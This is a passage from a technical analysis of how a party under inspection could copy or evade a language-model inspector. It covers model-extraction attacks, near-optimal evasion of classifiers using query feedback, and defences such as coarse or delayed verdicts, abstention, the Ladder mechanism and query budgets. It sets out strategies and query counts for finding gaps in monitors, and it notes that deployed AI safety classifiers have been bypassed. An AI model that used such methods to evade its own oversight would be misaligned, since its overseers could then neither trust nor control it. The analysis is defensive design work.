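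Carlini and colleagues claim that the number of queries and the computing time their attack needs grow only polynomially with the size of the network. They tested it mainly on a network with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The best earlier label-only attack, by Yi Chen and colleagues in 2024, had handled four neurons and would have needed 2^256 steps on this network.

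However, the test used more than labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that Carlini and colleagues calculated the tilts analytically and detected switching neurons from the network's internal state. The test also left out the time needed to group the bends, which Carlini and colleagues put at weeks for a naive version. A later edition of their paper includes a complete label-only attack, but on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons whose weights they constructed instead of training.

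Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) raise a more basic objection to the polynomial claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The attack can find a neuron only if some of its queries make that neuron switch on or off. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the deeper layers, some neurons were almost always on or almost always off, and the chance of seeing the most extreme ones switch fell exponentially with depth. An attacker with N queries will probably miss a neuron that switches less than once in N inputs, so the number of queries needed to recover every neuron can grow exponentially with depth.

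Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm because it contributes nothing, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer, their estimates of the weights in the tenth were slightly wrong, and collecting more bends reduced the error only up to a point.

They also propose a remedy. A neuron that never switches acts as a purely linear step, so the attacker can recover its effect from bends in the next layer. This worked very accurately in tests on a single layer, but they call both their attack and the original "entirely theoretical" because small numerical errors build up from layer to layer. If the attacker treats n neurons as permanently on and m as permanently off, and each departs from that state with probability at most q, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)q.

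The objection therefore weakens the claim about exact recovery, but it does less to show that an inspector is safe from copying. A party may ignore the neurons that rarely switch and get a copy that is right on nearly all ordinary cases. That copy could still fail on unusual conduct, which is where an inspector's gap may lie.

Two papers from August and September 2026 report attacks that use only labels, at least on small networks. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) group 2,000 bends in about a minute, which would take the original method an estimated 847 hours. Ito and colleagues (2026) find the signs without further queries by comparing the tilts already measured. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, their method got the sign right for 506 of 510 neurons, while the earlier method got 337 right from the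 same bends.

| Attack | Network | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers | No label-only count, since the test read internal values | All 935,370 parameters |
| Chen and colleagues | 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons | 21 million for layer 1, 1.8 billion for layer 2, 4.9 billion for layer 3 | Layers 1 and 2 and 26 of the 64 neurons in layer 3, without signs; weight errors below one ten-billionth |
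| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of test inputs |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) of test inputs |

Chen and colleagues also tried a network of the same shape as Carlini's. They recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second with about 7 million queries, but again used internal information to find the bends. On LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, they recovered the convolutional layers from labels alone with about 2 billion queries.

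The agreement rates in the table were measured on 100,000 random-noise inputs, so they do not show how often the copies would agree with the originals on real pictures. The recovery was nearly complete. Ito and colleagues found every neuron except those active on at most 1% of noise inputs.

Their attack uses most of its verdicts to collect bends, at around 265,000 verdicts each. For every bend, the attacker has to measure the tilt very precisely on both sides, in each of 784 input directions. Going from four hidden layers to six adds only about 4% more parameters, but the researchers collected 20 times as many bends and so used 20 times as many verdicts.

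Future attacks might lower these figures. The four-layer network has about 13,500 parameters, and writing them down as accurately as the attack recovered them would take about 17 bits each, or 230,000 bits in all. The attack used more than 20,000 times the minimum number of verdicts set by the transcript count. Nobody knows how much of that difference a better method could remove.

### From small networks to a language model

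A language model that can read training logs would probably have at least several billion parameters. A model with 7 billion would be about 7,500 times the size of Carlini's network and 500,000 times the size of the largest trained network in Ito and colleagues' complete attacks. Current methods need billions of verdicts to recover a few dozen neurons, so they cannot feasibly recover such a model's parameters from inspections.

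Language models differ from the attacked networks in more than size. The attacks rely on a boundary made of flat pieces with sharp bends, while language models typically contain smooth functions and attention, which multiplies parts of the input together. The attacker must also be able to submit any list of numbers and adjust it in minute steps. Text is made of separate words and symbols, with nothing halfway between "weather" and "weapons", and an inspected party must also make its records look real.

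Most of the attacks also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers in the network and the number of neurons in each. Shen and colleagues avoid this assumption by guessing each layer's width and checking for the inconsistencies that a wrong guess produces. But their attacker sees the network's raw numerical output, which an answer-only inspector does not reveal. Carlini and colleagues have suggested a way to infer the widths from bends, though Shen and colleagues know of no complete test of it on a deep network. Keeping the architecture secret may therefore offer some protection for now, but a designer should not rely on it for long.

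The difficulty of copying an inspector depends on the size of its secret part, which may be far smaller than the whole model. Gaikwad notes that many classifiers now consist of a small linear layer on top of an existing language model, and tests four text tasks of this kind. The language model turns each text into 384 numbers, and only the last layer is private. If an inspector worked this way and the party had the same language model, the formula for linear boundaries suggests that the party would need about 2,600 verdicts to copy the boundary with an error of 1%. It could need many more, because it would have to write texts that produce the numbers it wants. It is also unclear how well the attack would work if the party had a different language model.

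A hidden prompt could be even easier to identify. If the model is public and the party knows that the inspector uses one of a million candidate prompts, the party can run them all offline and look for cases on which they disagree. If each case splits the remaining candidates evenly, 20 verdicts identify the prompt. If the candidates differ only on rare cases, as with the exempt job, the party could need far more verdicts.

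The party may not need the whole boundary either. It can keep the rest of a computing job fixed and vary only the amount of computing, to find how much it can run before the inspector objects. If the inspector never passes a larger amount than one it flags, the boundary for that job is a single threshold, and six verdicts are again enough to find it among 64 possible values, however many parameters the inspector has.

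## Finding a gap without copying the boundary

A party that wants to break the rule undetected needs only one piece of conduct that the inspector passes and that still delivers most of what the party wanted from the violation. Searching for it can take far fewer verdicts than copying the inspector's boundary.

### The cheapest conduct that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, posed the problem for spam filters. A spammer has an ideal message, the one that makes the best sales pitch, but the filter blocks it. Every change to the message makes it less effective, and some changes do more harm than others. A cost function a(x) records how much the spammer loses by sending message x instead of the ideal one. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost at which anything gets through:

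MAC = min a(x), taken over every x that the filter passes.

Near-optimal evasion means finding a passed case within a factor F of this minimum, where F is slightly above 1, or perhaps 2.

In the 64-threshold example, suppose the state wants to run 164 units of undeclared computing and loses one point for each unit it gives up. If the hidden threshold is 130, the best it can do is 129 units, so the minimal adversarial cost is 35. With F = 1.5, any amount from 112 to 129 is near-optimal. With F = 2, 94 units is also near-optimal, and the treaty already allows that amount. The definition doesn't refer to the agreed rule, so a successful search may end at conduct the treaty permits.

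An evader can cross a linear boundary with the least effort by changing only the feature with the largest ratio |wᵢ|/cᵢ, where wᵢ is feature i's weight and cᵢ is the effort needed to change it by one unit. The same effort on any other feature moves the case less far toward the boundary. Lowd and Meek prove that when features vary continuously, an adversary can get within any chosen factor above 1 of the minimum effort, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. Their method estimates all the weights, so it still amounts to copying the boundary.

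Their result for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, shows that evading a filter can be easier than copying it. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Yet if every change counts equally, the adversary can always find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries and learning only part of how the filter works.

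Some boundaries are hard both to copy and to find a gap in. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that passes exactly two cases and flags all others. An adversary who knows one of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying every combination of features. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion combinations.

### When one side of the boundary is convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. An inspector that flags every job within a certain distance of a known prohibited job has a convex flagged side, and one that passes every job close enough to normal activity has a convex passed side. If the boundary is linear, both sides are convex.

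Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that a party can evade such classifiers near-optimally with polynomially many queries. Learning the whole boundary can take exponentially many in the number of features, a result they credit to Rademacher and Goyal (2009). Their bounds depend on which side is convex and how the party measures cost. In the table, D is the number of features and L is the number of halvings that would narrow the range of possible minimal costs to a factor of F if only one feature could vary.

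| Convex side | How costs add up | Queries for near-optimal evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Sum of the changes to each feature | At most on the order of L + √L · D, and at least the larger of D and L |
| Flagged | Straight-line distance | At least (F²/(F² − 1)) raised to the power (D − 2)/2 |
| Passed | Either | On the order of D⁵, apart from logarithmic factors |

An artificial example shows why copying the boundary can be much harder than finding a gap. Suppose an inspector measures 30 features and flags everything inside a 30-dimensional cube centred on the desired violation, except that its designers have shaved off some of the corners. The cube has 2³⁰ corners, and a verdict at one reveals nothing about the others, so an exact copy takes more than a billion verdicts. An evader can ignore the corners, because the smallest change that leads out of the cube alters a single feature and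 passes through the middle of one of the 60 faces, while getting near a corner means changing all 30 features.

Convexity also lets a few verdicts cover a large region. When the cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, all conduct that costs at most C forms a diamond with two corners per feature. If the inspector flags every corner and its flagged side is convex, it must flag everything in between. With 68 features, 136 verdicts can therefore rule out every evasion that costs C or less, although they leave most of the boundary unknown.

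Nelson and colleagues describe the difference in terms of the classifiers that still fit the transcript. Someone copying the boundary has to keep querying until these classifiers agree on nearly every case, while an evader can stop once one piece of conduct is near-optimal under all of them, however much they disagree elsewhere. The same reasoning gives the lower bound on queries. If the party has made fewer queries than the larger of D and L, two classifiers can return identical verdicts on everything it has tried but have no near-optimal evasion in common.

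A polynomial number of verdicts can still be too many to collect. With 68 features, D⁵ is about 1.5 billion, so at one verdict a week this method poses little threat to an inspector whose passed side is convex. Suppose instead that the flagged side is convex, the size of an edit is the sum of its changes, and the smallest edit that passes is between 1 and 1,000 points. Then L is 7 for F = 1.1, and Nelson and colleagues' basic search takes at most 2 × 68 × 7 = 952 verdicts. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 68. For a linear boundary the maximum falls to 476, not much below the 680 or so needed to copy the boundary to within a thousandth. The search saves many more verdicts when the boundary is complicated in places the evader never needs to visit.

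Exponential bounds, by contrast, can make evasion look harder than it is. When cost is straight-line distance, an evader with 68 features who insists on F = 1.1 needs at least 10²⁵ queries in the worst case. This lower bound drops to about 13,000 for F = 2 and only 49 for F = 3, though the true numbers may be higher. Once the evader accepts about 8.2 times the minimal cost (the square root of 68), Nelson and colleagues' search for summed costs is again enough. The difficulty of finding the best evasion therefore protects an inspector only if the evader has no use for a mediocre one.

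### What feedback was worth to spammers

An early experiment by Lowd and Meek, reported in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how useful verdicts are to a spammer. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. A spammer can get a blocked message through by adding words typical of legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through and how many test messages the spammer sent to find those words.

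| Feedback from the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| A few thousand test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Over 60,000 test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

Up to 150 words were enough against either filter without feedback, and about 30 were enough with it. The early verdicts helped most. Against the maximum entropy filter, the first 4,000 or so reduced the number of words needed by 129, and another 65,000 reduced it by only 11 more.

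The comparison probably understates the value of feedback. The figures without feedback come from the best of several word lists, but the spammer would have had to choose a list blindly, and the best list against one filter was the worst against the other. With an unlucky choice, the spammer would have needed 735 words instead of 149 against the maximum entropy filter. But a spammer without feedback could still get half of the blocked mail through by making messages longer, so withholding verdicts would not have stopped the evasion.

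These were simple word-counting filters from 2004, and their numbers don't apply to a language model that reads training logs. But researchers have reported getting past deployed AI safety classifiers using only flag-or-pass feedback.

### When an unpredictable boundary helps

The lower bound from Głuch and Urbanke helps the inspector. An attacker who accepts a failure rate of κ needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries, where s is the share of possible classifiers that any single attack can defeat. The bound tends to be higher for high-entropy boundaries, where s is small.

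How much protection this gives depends heavily on the kind of classifier. Głuch and Urbanke study a task in which the two classes of data lie along two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, has a boundary that wiggles depending on where the training examples fell. An attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because learning one stretch of the boundary reveals little about distant stretches. If the boundary is a straight line, the attacker can find two points on it and draw the rest, however many training examples there were.

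Accuracy can help too, if errors are hard to predict. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the share of cases that an attacker with full knowledge could push into error. Suppose that, at every point the attacker could use, training has at most a Cδ chance of producing a classifier that errs there. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. If the error rate is one in a million, half of all cases are vulnerable and C is 1, the attacker needs at least 18 queries. If some points are 100,000 times as error-prone as the average, the bound falls to a single query, so the theorem guarantees almost no protection for an accurate inspector whose errors are easy to predict.

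The bound assumes an attacker that has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples or the random choices made in training. An attacker that knew both the examples and the random choices could reproduce the classifier and would need no queries, so the bound does not protect an inspector whose model and prompt are open to the inspected party. The bound also assumes that the attacker must cause errors across a large share of cases, whereas a state may need only one gap.

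The same counting argument applies to finding one gap if s is redefined as the largest share of possible inspectors that any single violation would get past. After n verdicts, the party's chance of having found a violation that passes is at most 2ⁿ · s. To keep that chance below 1% through a year of weekly verdicts, s would have to be below about one in 450 quadrillion. If the party can tolerate only a few "violation" verdicts, s can be much larger, because fewer transcripts are possible.

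Entropy alone is a poor guide to s. The inspector with 1,000 possible thresholds and the one with 1,000 possible exempt jobs both have about 10 bits of entropy. With the threshold, the smallest possible excess gets past nearly all the candidates, so s is close to 1 and the party needs no verdicts. With the exempt job, each disguise works against one candidate in 1,000. The bound is then 10 queries, but the party needs about 500 on average.

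### From enough verdicts to evasion

The claim that enough verdicts permit evasion rests on five premises:

1. The inspector has a gap.
2. Its boundary stays fixed while the party collects verdicts and later acts on them.
3. The party can choose its queries freely.
4. The party knows which features of its conduct affect the verdict.
5. The evading conduct is still worth doing.

Nelson and colleagues assume that every known detection technique has blind spots. This generalises from experience, but it is a safe assumption for an inspector built on a language model. Designers can shrink the gap by making the inspector stricter, but it will then flag more legitimate conduct. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail (an overestimate, since some recipients mislabelled their messages), and the attacks still worked. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable.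 If the threshold in the 64-threshold example is 101, the most the state can do and still pass is 100 units, and no number of verdicts will turn that into a violation.

All the query bounds above assume a fixed boundary, the assumption that failed most clearly in the spam study. Lowd and Meek added helpful words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, retrained the filters with these messages included, and tested them on 5,000 others. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and more than 99.9%, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack. Retraining was the only defence they found effective, although they didn't test whether spammers could find new words just as quickly.

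This defence would be hard to use with an answer-only inspector. Retraining requires correctly labelled examples of violations that passed. A mail provider gets these from user complaints, but the other side of a treaty never sees the records behind a "no violation" verdict. Both parties would also have to approve any change to the inspector's code. The boundary may therefore stay fixed for years, which makes this premise stronger for an inspector than for a spam filter.

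Inspections differ from email most in how freely an adversary can choose queries. A spammer can open an account with the provider and send it test messages all day. At one verdict a week, the 3,083 tests in the shortest successful search would take 59 years, and even the minimum of 68 verdicts for a boundary with 68 features would take 16 months. The theorems also assume that the adversary can submit any combination of features. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real query has to be an actual object, such as an email, and that constructing one with the desired features is generally difficult. For each query, an inspected party has to run the computing job or forge convincing records of it, and a "violation" verdict may bring sanctions. These obstacles don't protect the inspector if the party can run it offline.

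Knowing the relevant features matters less than one might expect. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek gave their simulated spammer only part of the filter's vocabulary of nearly 290,000 features. The table gives the median number of changes that disguised a message and the median number of test messages for two word lists, one of 23,000 dictionary words and one of the 1,000 most common words.

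| Words available | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 23 changes (261,000 tests) | 10 changes (119,000 tests) |
| 1,000 | 34 changes (25,000 tests) | 12 changes (10,000 tests) |

With the shorter list, the spammer made somewhat more changes but sent less than a tenth as many tests. A list of 1,000 words picked at random did about as well. But partial knowledge was an obstacle in some runs. In 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% of runs against the other filter, the spammer never found a change that altered a verdict. The medians leave out these runs. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve the problem.

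The agreed rule gives an inspected party a hint that the spammer lacked, because it names the features that ought to matter, such as the amount of computing or its purpose. But a language model's verdict may also depend on unlisted features, such as the wording of a log file. The party can still vary what it controls and see whether the verdict changes, though with few verdicts it may miss the feature that would have changed the outcome.

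Evasion is worthwhile only if the minimal adversarial cost is less than the value of the violation. A spammer loses almost nothing by adding thirty words. A state that has to split a training run into small pieces, or disguise it as weather forecasting, may lose most of the military advantage it was after. A party that relies on an approximate search may also miss the evasions that are worthwhile. If the violation is worth 100 points and the minimal adversarial cost is 60, a search that only gets within a factor of 2 of the minimum could return an evasion with a cost of 120.

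The effort of the search also matters, but it matters less when the gap can be reused. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who will then send 10 million emails, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A state that finds a gap in a fixed inspector can use it in every later inspection period, so a search that would not be worth the effort for one hidden training run may be worth it over a long treaty.

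## Coarser and delayed verdicts

An answer-only inspector can leave details out of its verdicts, merge several verdicts into one, or delay their release for months. Coarsening means processing verdicts before release so that they reveal less.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that coarsening never adds information. Let B be the hidden boundary, V the verdicts and Z a report computed from V. Then

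I(B; Z) ≤ I(B; V),

where I(B; V), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which V reduces uncertainty about B. A party that held the full verdicts could compute the report for itself, so whatever it can do with Z it can also do with V. The same reasoning covers payoffs, so a coarser report is never worth more to a cheat than the full verdicts.

The inequality holds only if the report depends on the boundary through the verdicts alone, apart from random choices. If the inspector also uses other knowledge, such as how close a case came to the boundary, the report can reveal more than a plain verdict would. The inequality also sets no minimum reduction, and a party that controls its own conduct can often keep the reduction small.

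### Leaving out reasons and scores

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a language model in a trusted execution environment that answers questions about private files with one of four words: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak to the questioner at 80 bits per session.

The audited party receives much more, including a full log of the model's reasoning, which only that party can decrypt, as evidence for a possible court case. The party also serves the files, so it sees every file the model opens and every search the model runs. In a test on Rowstron's own code, one complicated question took 86 file and search requests. Rowstron publishes the auditor's code and does not try to hide its judgement, but a designer who wanted to keep the boundary secret would have to drop the log and conceal the requests.

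Explanations can greatly help someone copy a boundary. On the income-prediction task, Gaikwad gave an attacker a counterfactual along with each verdict, meaning the nearest case that would have received the opposite verdict. After 200 random queries, the copy's error was 1.8%, compared with 9.5% from verdicts alone. On two text tasks, the attacker reached 2% error with about 200 times fewer queries than random querying without explanations.

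Even these figures understate the danger, because Gaikwad's attacker did not use the fact that the shortest path from a case to a linear boundary meets it at a right angle. An attacker who uses this fact can learn both the boundary's direction and its position from a single exact counterfactual.

Scores can also leak by accident. A reader commenting on *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests using five models from five countries, with a gate that releases only the majority verdict. If the gate also released the vote count, a three-to-two split would probably indicate a borderline case. Response times could give a similar hint if the inspector takes longer on hard cases. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this.

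### One verdict for twelve inspections

Suppose a party expects twelve inspections, each with an independent 5% chance of a "violation" verdict. Each verdict has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so all twelve carry about 3.4 bits. If the inspector instead issues one report on whether there was any violation, the chance of a clean report is 0.95¹² = 54%. Since the odds are nearly even, the report carries about 1 bit. A report giving the number of violations would carry about 1.5 bits.

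This calculation treats the party's conduct as fixed, but the party decides what goes into the batch. If a state in the 64-threshold example obeys the limit in eleven inspections and runs 132 units in the twelfth, a report of "violation" can only refer to the twelfth. The state learns a full bit about the threshold, as it would from a separate verdict. It can therefore identify the threshold in six batches, so batching lengthens the search from six weeks to 72 but does not increase the number of "violation" verdicts.

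False alarms on lawful conduct make this trick less reliable. If each of the eleven lawful inspections has a 5% chance of a false alarm, all eleven pass only 57% of the time. For a test with an even chance of passing, the batch report then gives about 0.37 bits of information on the test's verdict. But a clean report still proves that all twelve passed, the result a cheat hopes for. The party can also fill the other eleven places with conduct it has already seen pass.

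### Delays and severity levels

A delay doesn't change the verdicts, but it makes the search less adaptive because the party must choose all its queries for a reporting period before it sees any of the answers. With n queries fixed in advance, it can sort a list of thresholds into n + 1 groups, so r periods are enough to search (n + 1)^r thresholds. The table shows how long a state needs to find one of 64 thresholds at one inspection a week.

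| Reporting period | Every verdict published | One "any violation" report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 78 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 104 weeks | 312 weeks |

When the inspector publishes every verdict, the state can offset some of the delay by testing many amounts at once, but on average about half of the first set get the verdict "violation". A state that can tolerate only one violation can test just one new amount per period, so quarterly publication lengthens its worst case from 63 weeks to almost 16 years.

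Another form of coarsening is to report only serious violations. Suppose the inspector in the example reports nothing below 132 units. Every threshold from 101 to 132 now produces the same reports, and the uncertainty that reports can resolve falls from 6 bits to 3.5. But if the state knows the severity level, it can run 131 units in every period without triggering a report. The rule reduces leakage by 2.5 bits by guaranteeing a gap of at least 31 units, which the state can use without making any queries.

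### The Ladder mechanism

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem with repeated feedback. Entrants submit predicted labels for a set of test cases, and a public leaderboard scores some of them against the hidden correct labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant can raise their score without any skill at prediction. The entrant submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them. With n hidden labels, the vote beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount on the order of √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on new cases.

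Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, hardly hinders this attack. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism withholds most of the scores instead:

1. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than a fixed step η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best figure again.

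With a suitable step, the Ladder's published figure stays, with high probability, within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true error rate of the best submission so far, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. No mechanism can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k/n). With 4,000 hidden labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions makes the bias from the random-list attack ten times larger under ordinary scoring, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

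The Ladder works because an error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a step of η only about 1/η times. A complete record of the feedback on k submissions therefore needs only the timing and new score of each improvement, which takes at most (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.1, that is about 183 bits, whereas publishing every score with the same rounding could take almost 3,500. With fewer possible records, there are fewer ways to fit a submission to quirks in the hidden labels.

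Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. Under Kaggle's scoring, the majority vote looked far better than chance on the 4,000 but was no better than chance on the rest. Under the Ladder, it gained no more than the best of k random lists would. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, although that competition had seen little overfitting.

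The guarantee weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company inspected through several subsidiaries might gain a similar advantage.

An inspector that publishes a compliance score could use the Ladder directly, but it would offer limited protection against a search for gaps. The Ladder suppresses small improvements and publishes large ones, and a violation that passes may well count as a large improvement. Its limit also depends on the best score improving only so many times, whereas verdicts on conduct can switch between "violation" and "no violation" indefinitely. Even 183 bits is about 30 times what the 64-threshold example requires.

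### A third answer

An inspector might also answer "uncertain". If it does so at random, it is only processing the verdict, so by the data-processing inequality its answers reveal no more than the verdicts would. But answering "uncertain" when a case is close to the boundary adds information that the verdict didn't contain.

For example, suppose the inspector answers "uncertain" for any amount within ten units of its threshold. At 132 units, 21 of the 64 thresholds give "violation", 21 give "uncertain" and 22 give "no violation". The query reveals about 1.58 bits instead of one.

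Yet such a buffer can help against a party that already knows the boundary. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models cases whose true values are spread evenly between −2 and 2, where only positive values deserve to pass. A party can disguise its value, but a disguise of more than K isn't worthwhile even if it earns a pass. Without abstention, every party between −K and 0 disguises its value and passes. If the classifier abstains on everything within K of 0, these parties can no longer pass.

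This is the best buffer if K is below 2 and an abstention is less than half as bad as a mistake for the classifier's operator. If abstentions are worse than that, the best buffer is half as wide and half of these violators get through. Honest people are also worse off, because deserving cases close to the line have to exaggerate how good they are to pass.

The model assumes that a state gains nothing from an "uncertain" verdict. If a treaty treats "uncertain" as a reason for further checks, then with the ten-unit buffer a state with a threshold of 130 can run at most 119 units and still get a clean verdict, so the gap shrinks from 29 amounts to 19. If "uncertain" has no consequences, the state can safely run up to 140 units, so the buffer widens the gap.

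Gaikwad's main result, from a single-author preprint, compares the two ways of abstaining. Let β be the share of ordinary cases that receive no verdict, d the VC dimension and θ the disagreement coefficient. The table omits constant and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Abstention rule | Party that knows the boundary and wants a pass close to it | Party learning the boundary to within an error α |
|---|---|---|
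| At random | Succeeds after 1/(1 − β) tries on average | d · θ · log(1/α)/(1 − β) queries, or about d/(α(1 − β)) at worst |
| Near the boundary | Never succeeds inside the buffer | d · log(1/α) queries |

The fast rate in the bottom row requires a buffer no wider than about α and a boundary that can be found by searching along d fixed lines, on each of which the verdict changes only once. Gaikwad proves that neither rule's answers can be turned into the other's by further processing, so the data-processing inequality cannot rank the rules, and which one is better depends on what the party already knows.

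An inspector may need both kinds of protection in turn, since the inspected party first has to learn the boundary and then exploits it. Against a party that already knows the boundary, a mixture that uses the random rule for a tenth of queries and the buffer for the rest would hold out for only about 14 tries at β = 30%. Gaikwad leaves open whether a rule that changes over time could do better.

### Whether random abstention slows a careful search

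With 68 features, an error of one in a thousand and 30% abstention, the table's worst case is about 97,000 queries for random abstention, compared with about 680 for abstention near the boundary. But Gaikwad concedes that this difference disappears when the boundary is a single threshold, because a party can ignore the abstentions and halve the range using ordinary verdicts.

As with plain verdicts, the worst-case proof does not cover a party that can fabricate rare cases. The boundaries in the proof differ only on d rare cases, and the party could submit each one until it received a verdict. This would take about 68/0.7 = 97 queries in total.

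The same objection applies to the boundaries for which Gaikwad proves the fast rate. That search also works by halving and needs only ordinary verdicts. If the inspector abstained at random on 30% of queries, a careful party would repeat each unanswered query, raising the total from about 680 to about 970. For such boundaries, random abstention at this rate seems to delay the party by a factor of only about 1.4.

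Other work on active learning supports the distinction between choosing real cases and inventing new ones. Hanneke and Yang (2014) derive their worst-case counts in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* for learners that select from a pool of existing cases. Wang and Dughmi (2026) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that some boundaries, including straight lines in two dimensions, are slow to learn from a pool but exponentially faster with invented queries.

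If all real cases lie on a circle, for instance, a line may cut off a tiny arc anywhere on it, and finding that arc by trying real cases is as slow as finding the exempt kind of job. A party that can invent extreme cases can find the line quickly by halving, because far outside the circle about half of all directions lie beyond the line. An inspector that rejected records unlike any real ones would prevent this. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) restricts invented queries in the same way.

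Gaikwad's warning about abstaining near the boundary still holds for some narrow gaps. Suppose 1,000 kinds of job are arranged in a line by similarity, and the inspector confidently passes one exempt kind but answers "uncertain" for the 50 kinds on either side of it. A party that tests every hundredth kind soon gets an "uncertain" and can then find the edge of the uncertain range by binary search. It locates the exempt kind in fewer than 20 queries, whereas plain verdicts would take about 500. Gaikwad's proof does not cover this case because the verdict changes twice along the line.

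The experiment on a party that knows the boundary is weaker evidence than it appears. On two tasks, a simulated attacker chose cases near the boundary that it knew deserved to pass, and had up to 50 tries to get a pass confirmed. It succeeded in all 200 trials without abstention and in all 200 with 30% random abstention, but never when the inspector abstained near the boundary.

However, Gaikwad let the attacker use only cases inside the buffer, so the attack was certain to fail. The buffer covered about 90% of the available cases, three times the abstention rate of the random rule. Even a random rule that abstained 90% of the time would let the attacker succeed in 99.5% of trials, so this mismatch does not explain the whole difference. But an inspector that abstains that often is of little use. The other half of the comparison remains untested, because Gaikwad's learning experiments used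 counterfactuals rather than a third answer.

### What coarse verdicts cost

Less detail makes honest mistakes harder to correct. Rowstron ran an early version of the auditor on his own system and received a written assessment that the code lacked the query limits described in the paper. He found such assessments accurate enough to use for testing the code. A lawful company would want the same help but would not get it from the single word "violation" three months later.

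Short answers can also hide how close a decision was. Rowstron audited the code behind 21 papers twice and supplied the wrong paper the second time. Three of the questions were about the code's own quality, so the paper should not have mattered, yet 18 of the 63 one-word answers changed. Rowstron considers most of these cases borderline and advises reading the full assessment.

Batching weakens deterrence unless the penalty grows with the batch. In the earlier payoff example, with one point for each undetected unit and a penalty of 64, the state did best to comply. Suppose the inspector now issues one report for twelve inspections but the penalty stays the same. If the state runs j units over the limit every time, its expected payoff is

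12j(1 − j/64) − j.

The state can expect to gain the most, about 161 points per batch, by going 29 units over the limit. The penalty would have to be about twelve times as large to make compliance the best choice again. Once a state has broken the rule in a batch, it also has no reason to stop before the report comes out.

Coarse accusations are also hard to contest. A party accused of a violation at some point in a twelve-week period may not know which records to produce on appeal. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if one side treats every technical fault as deliberate cheating. It calls for an agreed procedure that releases more detail in stages until the parties can attribute the problem to error or malice.

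Such a procedure would let an inspector publish coarse verdicts by default and give reasons only after an accusation. A party could then provoke an accusation to obtain the reasons, so any limit on leakage has to count what the inspector reveals during appeals.

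## Query budgets and the detection of probing

A query budget, which caps the number of verdicts a party may obtain, can also limit leakage. (A budget can also count privacy loss, a measure from differential privacy.) The cap protects the boundary only if it is lower than the number of verdicts the party needs to locate it. The pace of inspection determines how long the party takes to collect those verdicts.

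### From verdicts to years

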